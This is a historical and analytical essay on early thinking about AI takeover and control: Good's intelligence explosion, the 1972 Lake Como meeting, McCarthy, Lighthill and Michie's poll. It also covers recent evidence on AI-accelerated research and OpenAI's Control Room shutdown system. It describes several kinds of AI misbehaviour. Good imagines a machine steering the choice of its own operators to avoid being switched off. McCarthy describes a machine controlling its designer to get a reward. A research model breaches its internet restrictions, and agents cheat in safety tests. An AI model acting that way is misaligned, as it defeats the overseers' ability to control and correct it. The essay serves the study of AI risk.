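He had a stronger answer to critics who thought that machines could have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. Such missiles are dangerous even though they have no feelings.

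Good wanted only one of these "futuristic oracles" to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he added. He presented this cheerfully as a possible route to world government, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. But it would also be a takeover, because the machines, rather than the two governments, would decide who governs the world.

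### The 1965 paper and Good's change of mind

Good developed the argument in two talks, at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in January 1963. He dated the first draft of the resulting paper to April 1963 and the final version to May 1964, in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Barrat treats the two talks as the origin of the intelligence explosion idea, although the IBM lecture already contained it.

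*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the best-known early statement of the intelligence explosion, begins with a sentence that later writers usually leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects Good's wish to build the machine quickly to the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems that Good thought people were not clever enough to solve alone. Most of the paper is about the brain, and about 4 of its more than 50 pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading AI models do.

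Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the passage often drop this condition. The condition is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it. They could rely on its answer only if it were obedient enough to answer honestly, and then they would already have much of the control they were asking about.

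Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had argued that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at a human-level machine, but thought an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much. He gave no calculation for the factor of two in that passage. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* quotes him as judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

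Barrat reports that Good later reversed himself. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then 82, an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, described it as his words during the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

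This is good evidence because it is Good's own text and fits what Pendleton remembered before she found it. But Barrat is the only witness here to have published it, and his book argues for the same conclusion. Good also wrote only that he "suspects" this, which is milder than a flat reversal. His reason was that he no longer believed rival countries would handle the machines sensibly, a problem he had left in 1962 for the machines to sort out at a summit. He did not report finding a mistake in his reasoning about the machines themselves.

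### The intelligence explosion, step by step

Good packed the argument into three sentences. Written out in full, with the assumptions he left unstated, it runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design machines better than people can.
3. A designer that good can produce a machine better than itself.
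4. Each new machine can do the same, and quickly enough for the improvements to mount up fast.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore soon leave human intelligence far behind.

The assumption that a machine can improve on itself is plausible, since human designers built the first one and a better designer ought to be able to beat their work. But it doesn't follow strictly from the definition, because people might have needed thousands of engineers and several decades to build the first machine, and might have used up the easy improvements on the way.

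The conclusion does not concern control, so Good needed two more claims to argue that people would lose it: that the machine's aims might differ from people's, and that people would be unable to stop it.

The assumption about speed is easier to examine with some arithmetic, which is not Good's. Suppose that the first redesign takes T years and that each later one takes r times as long as the one before. After n redesigns the total time is

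S = T + rT + r²T + … + rⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying everything by r and subtracting the result from S cancels all the middle terms, which leaves S − rS = T − rⁿT. If r is not 1, this gives

S = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below T/(1 − r), however many redesigns there are. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows invented cases in which the first redesign takes two years.

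| r | Years for 5 redesigns | Years for 10 redesigns | Upper limit in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | just under 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 1.2 | 14.9 | 51.9 | none |

If r is 0.5, all the redesigns happen within four years, so a person who took that long to notice what was happening would miss every one. If r is 1.2, the tenth redesign alone takes more than ten years.

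### What r depends on

Each new machine works faster than the last, which lowers r, but each improvement may be harder to find, which would raise it. If the next redesign needs 1.5 times as much work and the new machine works twice as fast, r is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the new machine works only 1.2 times as fast, r is 1.25 and the process slows down. Good's premises imply that a better machine can design a still better one, but they don't determine r because they don't specify how much faster the new machine works or how much harder the next problem is.

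The ratio r need not stay constant either. Suppose the first redesign takes 18 months of thinking and 6 months of building and testing, and only the thinking time halves with each redesign. The redesigns then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months. The ratio of each redesign's time to the previous one's climbs from about 0.63 to 0.79 and keeps rising towards 1, because no redesign can take less than 6 months.

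Good knew of some reasons for doubt. In 1962 he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business. One of the book's editors added a note to the chapter suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. If designing better minds is a problem of that kind, r will be high.

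But a value of r below 1 does not guarantee explosive improvement, because the sum counts redesigns, not how much each one improves the machine. A thousand redesigns in four years would change little if each brought a tenth of the previous improvement. And people could fall far behind even if r were exactly 1. If every redesign took two years and doubled the machine's ability, it would be 1,024 times as capable after 20 years. That would meet Good's 1962 definition of "explosive", which was far faster than any science had ever developed.

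### Can AI systems do AI research?

For decades, nobody had measurements relevant to this argument. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how much difference this makes. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

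At twice the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If that counts as one of Good's steps, the ratio r was about 0.5, or between about 0.33 and 0.77 using METR's range. But an explosion requires r to stay low through many steps, and this is only one. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

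A second measure points to very fast progress without clear acceleration. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If each doubling counts as a redesign, a steady doubling time means that r is 1. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so a small change in r would be difficult to detect.

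The same update bears on whether machines can do all the work of designing machines. METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training has improved models most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for the choice of what to research next.

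OpenAI's internal figures are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the present gap, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers. But OpenAI's success rate on these two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the present gap gives little reassurance about where r is heading.

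All this counts against Good's view that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was nearly powerful enough to start the explosion. Today's models speed up AI research while still failing at important parts of it, so the transition has been longer than he feared in 1958. He had hoped ordinary computers would lengthen it in this way. People have had some warning, but it is less clear whether they have used it. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round of development leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Wiener had the same worry about speed in a different setting.

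### What people made of it in the 1960s

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, accepted much of the argument. He wrote that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep some sort of control over them, "assuming that we would want to".

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted this in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He called the last phrase ominous and complained that hardly any studies of the social effects of computers had faced it. Good had also compared building an ultraintelligent machine to playing with fire, adding that fire once "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke quoted this too, and replied that this time people may be the other animals, "and look what's happened to them."

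Clarke did not develop this sharp reply. He described the intelligence explosion but wrote very little about how to control it. He repeated Good's line about the last invention without the condition that the machine be docile. Most of the essay concerns leisure, unemployment and the ideal size of the human population, which he put at perhaps a million.

A writer named Cade had examined control more closely in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. Cade argued that a government could keep a superhuman machine safe by restricting the information it receives, but the machine would then give poor advice on politics and economics. If the government lifted the restrictions, it would in effect hand the country over to the machine. Cade expected governments to take that risk, because any nation led by such a machine would soon dominate those without one. This is an early objection to confinement,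 and Good gave a similar reason for his pessimism in 1998.

### Why the power switch may fail

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and responded to the remedy Turing had mentioned on the radio, cutting the machine's power. Good thought that people who proposed standing ready to do this had overlooked the operators. The machine could recommend whom to hire as operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also turn the public against its opponents by calling them "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, get the authorities to imprison or execute them. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the motivation of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

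In Good's story, until the robots arrive, an operator can still switch the machine off but doesn't want to. The machine brings this about through advice alone, and people approve each step because it looks reasonable. In Wiener's account, by contrast, the operator might not know when to use the switch.

The scenario requires the machine to have some reason to stay switched on. Good did not give one in the passage, but instrumental convergence would provide it, since staying on helps with almost any task. Samuel had unintentionally allowed for such a reason when he accepted that a machine could have subsidiary intentions.

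It also depends on people taking a machine's advice about its own supervision. Refusing to ask for such advice would be sensible, but that rule is hard to apply to a machine that advises on everything else. In 1962 Good wanted his oracle to make political and economic suggestions, and a suggestion about pay or retirement ages could affect who guards the switch without mentioning the switch.

Good called for an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Nothing came of the proposal. The paper drew brief attention because Good had let slip details of his wartime work with Turing, but the first article to cite it for its treatment of superintelligence seems to date from 2012. That discussion was probably easy to overlook because it appeared in a survey of thirteen generations of computers, published in the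 first issue of a journal of environmental studies. There is no sign that anyone examined the argument and rejected it, so the neglect is weak evidence about its quality. Good's better-known 1965 paper did find readers, including Vernor Vinge, who built on it in 1993.

Good himself may have put some readers off. In the 1970 paper, he also imagined a world in which people had died out and unconscious machines carried on. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero and thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he considered the value of those societies negative.

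### OpenAI's 35-second switch

OpenAI faced a real version of the switch problem in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

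In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. When a person or a monitoring system orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from it. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic.

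Control Room's design answers part of Good's argument. Good's machine keeps running unless someone acts, so it only has to make sure that nobody does. Under Control Room, a model needs continual permission to run, and the service refuses every request if it breaks down. The system also doesn't rely on the job to obey an order to stop. But it works only for models running on OpenAI's own computers, and the 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to intervene. The confusion in September was over that decision. No machine had persuaded anyone to do anything, so the incident does not confirm Good's story of manipulation, but it supports his view that a shutdown can fail because of the people around the switch, before the switch itself fails.

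Automation can shorten the decision as well, because the monitoring systems can order a job to stop without waiting for a person. Good imagined a machine that would have to persuade people to replace its operators with robots, whereas OpenAI has deliberately given software part of the operators' work so that it can stop trouble quickly. If the monitoring systems miss the trouble, though, they send no order and the 35 seconds never start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside other safeguards, including closed environments and tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Such tests are close to what Good meant by keeping an eye on a machine's motivation.

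## What did AI researchers conclude when they met in 1972 to discuss threats from their own work?

In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. None was formed, but in August of that year Donald Michie, one of his closest friends, began arranging a meeting on the subject. Michie had broken codes with Good at Bletchley Park, later became a geneticist, and now directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. He corresponded for almost two years with the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, which agreed to pay for the meeting. From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at the foundation's conference centre, Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, to discuss what their field might do to humanity.

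Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers, and found only one earlier historical account that mentioned it, by Margaret Boden. Boden wrote that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, refused to go because he thought it too soon to speculate, but the foundation's records list him as an expert speaker.

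### Who came to Lake Como

McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Alan Robinson from Syracuse, and Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. (McCarthy had written to Michie on Stanford letterhead that April, though Powell places him at MIT.) Peter Will worked for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. Michie and Peter Landin, of Queen Mary College in London, were the only two from British universities. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor".

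Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, classed her with the other participants' wives. The written outline of the discussion also omits her. Olson wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

The reading list was also narrow. Michie chose Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers unrelated to social effects, and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who doubted that computer scientists would protect the public from computers. Michie left out Wiener's lecture, so the readings covered the argument about superintelligence but not the one about a fast machine with the wrong purpose.

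Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped to found Michie's department and had since left it, wrote the paper that had won over the foundation's advisers. He compared intelligent machines with the clock, the steam engine and the horse-drawn bus. The buses had led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where residents fell ill, and nobody would have foreseen this by looking at a bus. Gregory also argued that measuring the results of a machine that acted as a judge could not settle whether to use one, because the question was a moral one. He did not attend the meeting in Italy, where the group mostly made forecasts.

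### The dangers they listed

In April 1971 Michie planned to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". He described its subject as possible threats to people, such as unemployment, damage to their intellectual self-image and military dangers. By the time it met, he had changed the title to *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the participants were to discuss good uses as well as bad.

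Green wrote an unpublished outline of the discussion, and Powell reports six dangers it described. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they no longer understood complex systems. Automatic networks that ran a city might disregard human values. Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or might make a democracy tyrannical by improving its methods of watching, persuading and coercing its citizens. Countries might enter "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence. The group also discussed people merging with computers to form "mixed societies", but could not agree on whether that would be good or bad.

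Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*), described how city networks might become dangerous. Engineers would extend ordinary systems that control factories or look up records, and join them together until they ran the telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. Michie thought conventional computing would lead to this anyway. Later the networks would probably gain the ability to plan and make decisions, using methods first developed for robots in space and under the sea. City dwellers could then become dependent on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled.

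Powell criticises the group for focusing on future machines that match human intelligence and neglecting harms that might come sooner. That is fair to much of the discussion, but not to the part about city networks, an early example of passive loss of control. Such a network could go wrong while being far less intelligent than its engineers.

The group proposed mostly technical remedies. It wanted to address the threat from complex systems through more research on programs that could understand other programs and systems that could understand other systems. Michie also recommended procedures for auditing programs, and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. OpenAI's monitoring software, which can stop another model's job, is a similar idea. One difficulty with this approach is that people still have to understand the program that analyzes the others.

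Bobrow proposed that governments guard against megalomaniacs by controlling access to large databases, and Green's outline adds that the state could monitor critical points in society. This conflicts with the fear of tyranny on the same list, because a state that controls the databases already has what a tyrant would want. None of the remedies would have slowed anyone's research.

### McCarthy's letter

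McCarthy had sent Michie his position in advance, in a letter dated 21 April 1972 with eleven numbered points. He began by accepting most of what Good had said about machines' ability. He wrote that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take, because it needed fundamental discoveries and perhaps a Newton or an Einstein to make them. He thought it might take five years or 500. In his third point he dismissed the idea of robots as people's equal partners, since a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer. This is a simpler route to superintelligence than Good's, because someone only has to move the machine to faster hardware and the machine doesn't have to design anything.

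McCarthy was nonetheless calm, and he explained why in his fourth and fifth points. He thought robots were unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because programmers would have to deliberately build in the complexity of human motivation. He argued that it was easier and better to program machines to tell people how to achieve their goals within set limits. People could also devise safeguards that let them understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. With AI, he believed, they would understand the effects of different policies much better than they did in 1972.

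The point about goals is a good reply to Čapek's play, but it overlooks instrumental convergence, the tendency of a machine to seek power because power helps with its task. McCarthy came very close to that idea in points 7 and 8, which distinguish two ways of building an intelligent machine. In the first, which he favoured and thought most likely to succeed, researchers work out what intelligence is and write programs accordingly. In the second, they build a system that improves itself without anyone understanding the improvements. He warned that this could be dangerous without precautions. For example, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button may do so more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

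In one sentence of the letter, McCarthy described a machine that seeks power over a person only as a means to a reward someone gave it to pursue. He added, correctly, that work of this kind was still too primitive to be dangerous. But his reassurance applied mainly to a different kind of AI from the one his successors built. The leading developers have since taken something much closer to the second route, training neural networks with rewards without fully understanding what the training changes. Some of the resulting agents cheat in safety tests.

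His ninth point was that policy could wait, because by the time people understood intelligence well enough to produce it, they would know much more about what different policies would do. He added that they could also ask the machine, but this suggestion has the same flaw as Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it. The rest of the point assumes that people would understand intelligence before they produced it. On the second route they need not, so those who postponed the decision could have a working machine and no better idea of what to do about it. By his own estimate, the discovery might be five years away, so waiting was safe only if people could develop safeguards in less time than that.

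He also considered whether scientists should refuse AI's help, as mountain climbers refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. He thought people had too many urgent technical problems for that, and that if science had to become a game, "better later than sooner".

McCarthy's remaining points concerned society. He thought the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation, which he saw as part of a larger question about what people would want if they knew everything and had power limited only by physical law. He thought programs based on existing knowledge were no different in kind from other gains in productivity. He expected them to matter less than the "home console" and the information systems that would come with it, which was a good guess about the next few decades. He ended by doubting that the conference was of any use, which may have given rise to the story that he didn't attend.

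### How he ranked AI beside nuclear and biological technology

Powell reports no comparison with nuclear weapons or biology in Green's outline, where databases appear only as something a dictator might misuse. McCarthy made that comparison in a 1973 memo on the state of the field, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He held that people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to and that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable machine, even in a war, so AI was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully. He also thought that little could or should be done yet, because methods of control ought to be based on a better understanding of intelligence.

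The ranking was reasonable for 1973, when nuclear weapons could destroy cities and Stanford's robot project, as Michie reported that year, had got as far as assembling a car's water pump. But McCarthy's reason for it, that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, is weak because it doesn't cover people who build one by mistake. Nobody gains from an uncontrollable epidemic either, and people worry about those because a laboratory can release one by accident. Wiener's bottle manufacturer also did not want a factory that would ruin him.

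By contrast, biologists met in 1975 to agree on precautions for a new technique of their own, recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They could already make such DNA when they met.

### The case for waiting

At the end of the Serbelloni meeting, the participants signed a joint conclusion that computer science and automation were having "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences". But they did not commit to any action, and thought that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. Balfour told Michie that month that he was not sure the time was right for such an exercise. Olson noticed similar doubts in the rest of the group.

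This is easier to defend than its critics usually admit. Researchers in 1972 mostly built programs from logic and explicit rules, and Powell points out that the field later largely abandoned these for neural networks. If the group had drawn up detailed safety rules for intelligent machines, it would have designed them for the wrong kind of program.

But other measures didn't depend on the design. A city can keep people in charge of its electricity supply whatever program does the planning, and governments can try to restrain a race without knowing which method will win it. The group had thought of both dangers. It also failed to say who would call the next meeting, or what would count as the significant degree of development that should prompt it, so nobody could tell later whether machines had reached that point.

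### The Lighthill report

Michie's more immediate problem was a review of AI commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and wanted an outsider's view, so its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to provide one. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day, and that the council had given the supposedly independent inquiry some initial direction.

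The council published his survey early in 1973, with several replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill split AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which was mainly building robots. He saw some respectable progress in the first two and very little in the third, which was Michie's field.

His technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through combinations of facts soon has too many to search, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twelve have about 479 million. Programs overcame this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular task. Even then, the best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs. To him, a general-purpose intelligent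 program seemed "as remote as ever", and he expected funding for the bridge work to run out eventually.

Able scientists had written to Lighthill that they thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He cited their letters as examples of wild prediction. A warning that machines might take over relied on the same forecast, so a British researcher who gave one in 1973 would have risked sounding like one of Lighthill's correspondents.

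The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes Michie's published reply as an impassioned defence of the work at Edinburgh, in which he also argued for more money. The reply failed, and the introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade.

### Was "too early" an excuse?

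Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate, since they spent five days doing so. She thinks they made the claim because they feared for their research funding and because they had faith, influenced by their politics, in what their own research would achieve. She also notes that Michie's plan of April 1971 mentioned only threats, whereas Green's outline of 1972 had roughly as many benefits as risks. Lighthill's inquiry began between the two documents. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

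The dates only partly fit this account. Powell writes that when Michie settled the final agenda, he already knew the report would move money away from his work. But Lighthill's survey is dated July 1972, and Agar's references date Michie's written reaction to August, both after the meeting. The February letter shows that Michie knew of the inquiry and was anxious about it, but it reads as if he still hoped to win. Powell is more careful about the change in the agenda, writing only that the report "might have influenced" him.

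A British funding decision also explains little about the other participants, since seven of the ten worked for American or Japanese employers or universities. Powell replies that the British and American governments were both cutting back on basic research, so the Americans may have worried about their own funding. But Balfour, one of the doubters, had no grant to lose.

Michie had the most to lose and was the keenest to continue. Against Balfour's advice, he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group. He tried to hold a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed a course on it for Edinburgh undergraduates. As his colleagues lost interest, he turned to outsiders such as the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour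 politician Shirley Williams.

The evidence against McCarthy is weaker than it looks. Powell takes the words "too early to speculate" from the same page of Boden's book where she wrongly says that McCarthy stayed at home. In his letter, McCarthy speculated freely but wanted to postpone policy, which is a consistent position even if it is mistaken. His 1973 memo also fits poorly with the idea that he feared for funding. It was meant to inform decisions about American government support for AI, yet in it he called progress in the theory "disappointingly slow".

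The best support for Powell's suspicion is a comparison she does not draw. In *Nature*, Michie told the public about the city networks but left out the megalomaniacs, the democratic tyranny and the cut-throat competition. He gave more space to the benefits, including hobbyists who would build their own houses with a computer's help. He seems to have been tactful, plausibly because of funding. But in the same article, which cites Lighthill's forthcoming report, he told readers that a sizeable share of his colleagues took the risk of a machine takeover seriously. If he had wanted to hide the subject from his funders, he would have left that out first. Judging by these documents, the participants softened their message and avoided committing themselves, but most of them probably did believe it was too early to act.

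### The poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie gave each participant at Villa Serbelloni two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. It asked when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, how that would affect human intellectual and cultural life, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". Powell reports the questions but not the answers.

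His *Nature* article of 23 February 1973 reports the results of a larger 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. About half of those who answered the question about takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, which is compatible with thinking that it might end in disaster.

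Michie presented the answers about timing as a graph. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, describes it in *Michie Survey* as a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counts 63 answers and puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. No machine matched an adult in every area in 2022. But given what AI models can do in late 2026, the median looks only somewhat early, and it was much better than the forecasts in the letters that annoyed Lighthill.

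Grace adds that respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years would have had to round to 20 or 50. If many rounded up, the true median was well below 50 years.

The figures on takeover are vaguer still. Michie didn't report how many people answered that question, how the 67 were chosen, or what they took "takeover" to mean. "Negligible" and "substantial" have no agreed size, and "ultimate" doesn't specify a date. The missing response count matters most. If all 67 answered, about 33 thought the risk was more than negligible. If only 40 answered, and the other 27 skipped the question because they found it silly, that number falls to about 20, or 30% of the 67.

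It isn't certain who ran the poll. Michie wrote only that it had taken place, and AI Impacts could not tell whether it was his. Powell treats it as Michie's and identifies the questionnaire as the one he had used at Villa Serbelloni. She is probably right, since a copy survives in the foundation's files. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) published what appears to be the same data in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They mainly surveyed experts about future AI products, and called machines "still remote" from human-level thought. At least one later collection of forecasts counted the two as separate surveys, which Grace thinks was an accident.

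Despite these gaps, the poll makes it hard to argue that early experts ignored the idea of losing control to machines. Dozens of specialists were asked about it in 1972, and perhaps a third to a half of them thought the risk worth taking seriously. Grace suggests that later readers got the wrong impression of early forecasts partly because people tend to be more optimistic in public statements than in surveys. The same may be true of statements about danger. Samuel published his claim that AI was neither a myth nor a threat under his own name, while the people who ticked "substantial" remained anonymous.

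However, answering the poll took little effort and committed nobody to anything. Michie could not even get the small group from Lake Como to meet again. Most of those polled expected human-level machines to be at least 20 years away, so anyone who accepted McCarthy's argument for waiting could call the risk substantial and continue working as before.

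## Who took the idea seriously between the mid-1970s and the 1990s?

After 1973 most experts stopped discussing machines as clever as people, so they had little reason to discuss losing control of one. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) counted only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. He knew of no survey of experts on the question between the 1972 poll and 2005. A few people still discussed the idea that machines might take over, and one of the clearest warnings appeared at the back of a science-fiction book.

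### Why takeover came to look remote

Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974. He found the field growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined the laboratory a few years later, it was clear that the methods behind the early, simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. In 1977 John McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that success would take five to 500 years, the same range he had given Michie in 1972.

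Funding cuts explain less about why few people took the idea seriously than people often suppose. The American defence research agency cut its AI funding at about the time of the Lighthill report in Britain. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates a boom from 1975, because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Researchers moved to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. The best known, R1, worked out the parts needed for computer orders, which gave nobody a reason to worry about machines taking over. By 1986 it was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year.

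Researchers also had a reputation to protect. Drew McDermott, an AI scientist, wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". In 1984 he chaired a panel where senior researchers warned that inflated promises could bring on an "AI winter". Anyone who warned of takeover had to assume that the field would succeed spectacularly, and researchers had learned to avoid claims like that. This probably discouraged some of them from raising the subject, although, as Muehlhauser points out, most AI papers had never discussed the pace of progress.

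Slow progress in AI was a good reason to expect the danger later, but it was not evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent machine once they had one.

### Weizenbaum's case against handing over judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, the field's most prominent internal critic in these years, worried about computers that already existed. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and was disturbed that people responded to it as if it understood them. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, was about tasks that people should not give to computers.

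Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever people cannot put into language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

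McCarthy took Weizenbaum to be claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoting his own book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He objected instead that a computer learns from a different kind of life than a person does, so its intelligence, however great, would remain alien to some human affairs.

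Weizenbaum even allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatric clinic. But it would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", a passage that *Judging Computation* reprints. Here he differs most from those who feared superintelligence. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be safe if people could give it the right aims. Weizenbaum would have objected as much to a machine judge with perfect aims and a perfect record as to a stupid one. He objected to people giving up their own judgment, which they could already do with the computers of 1976.

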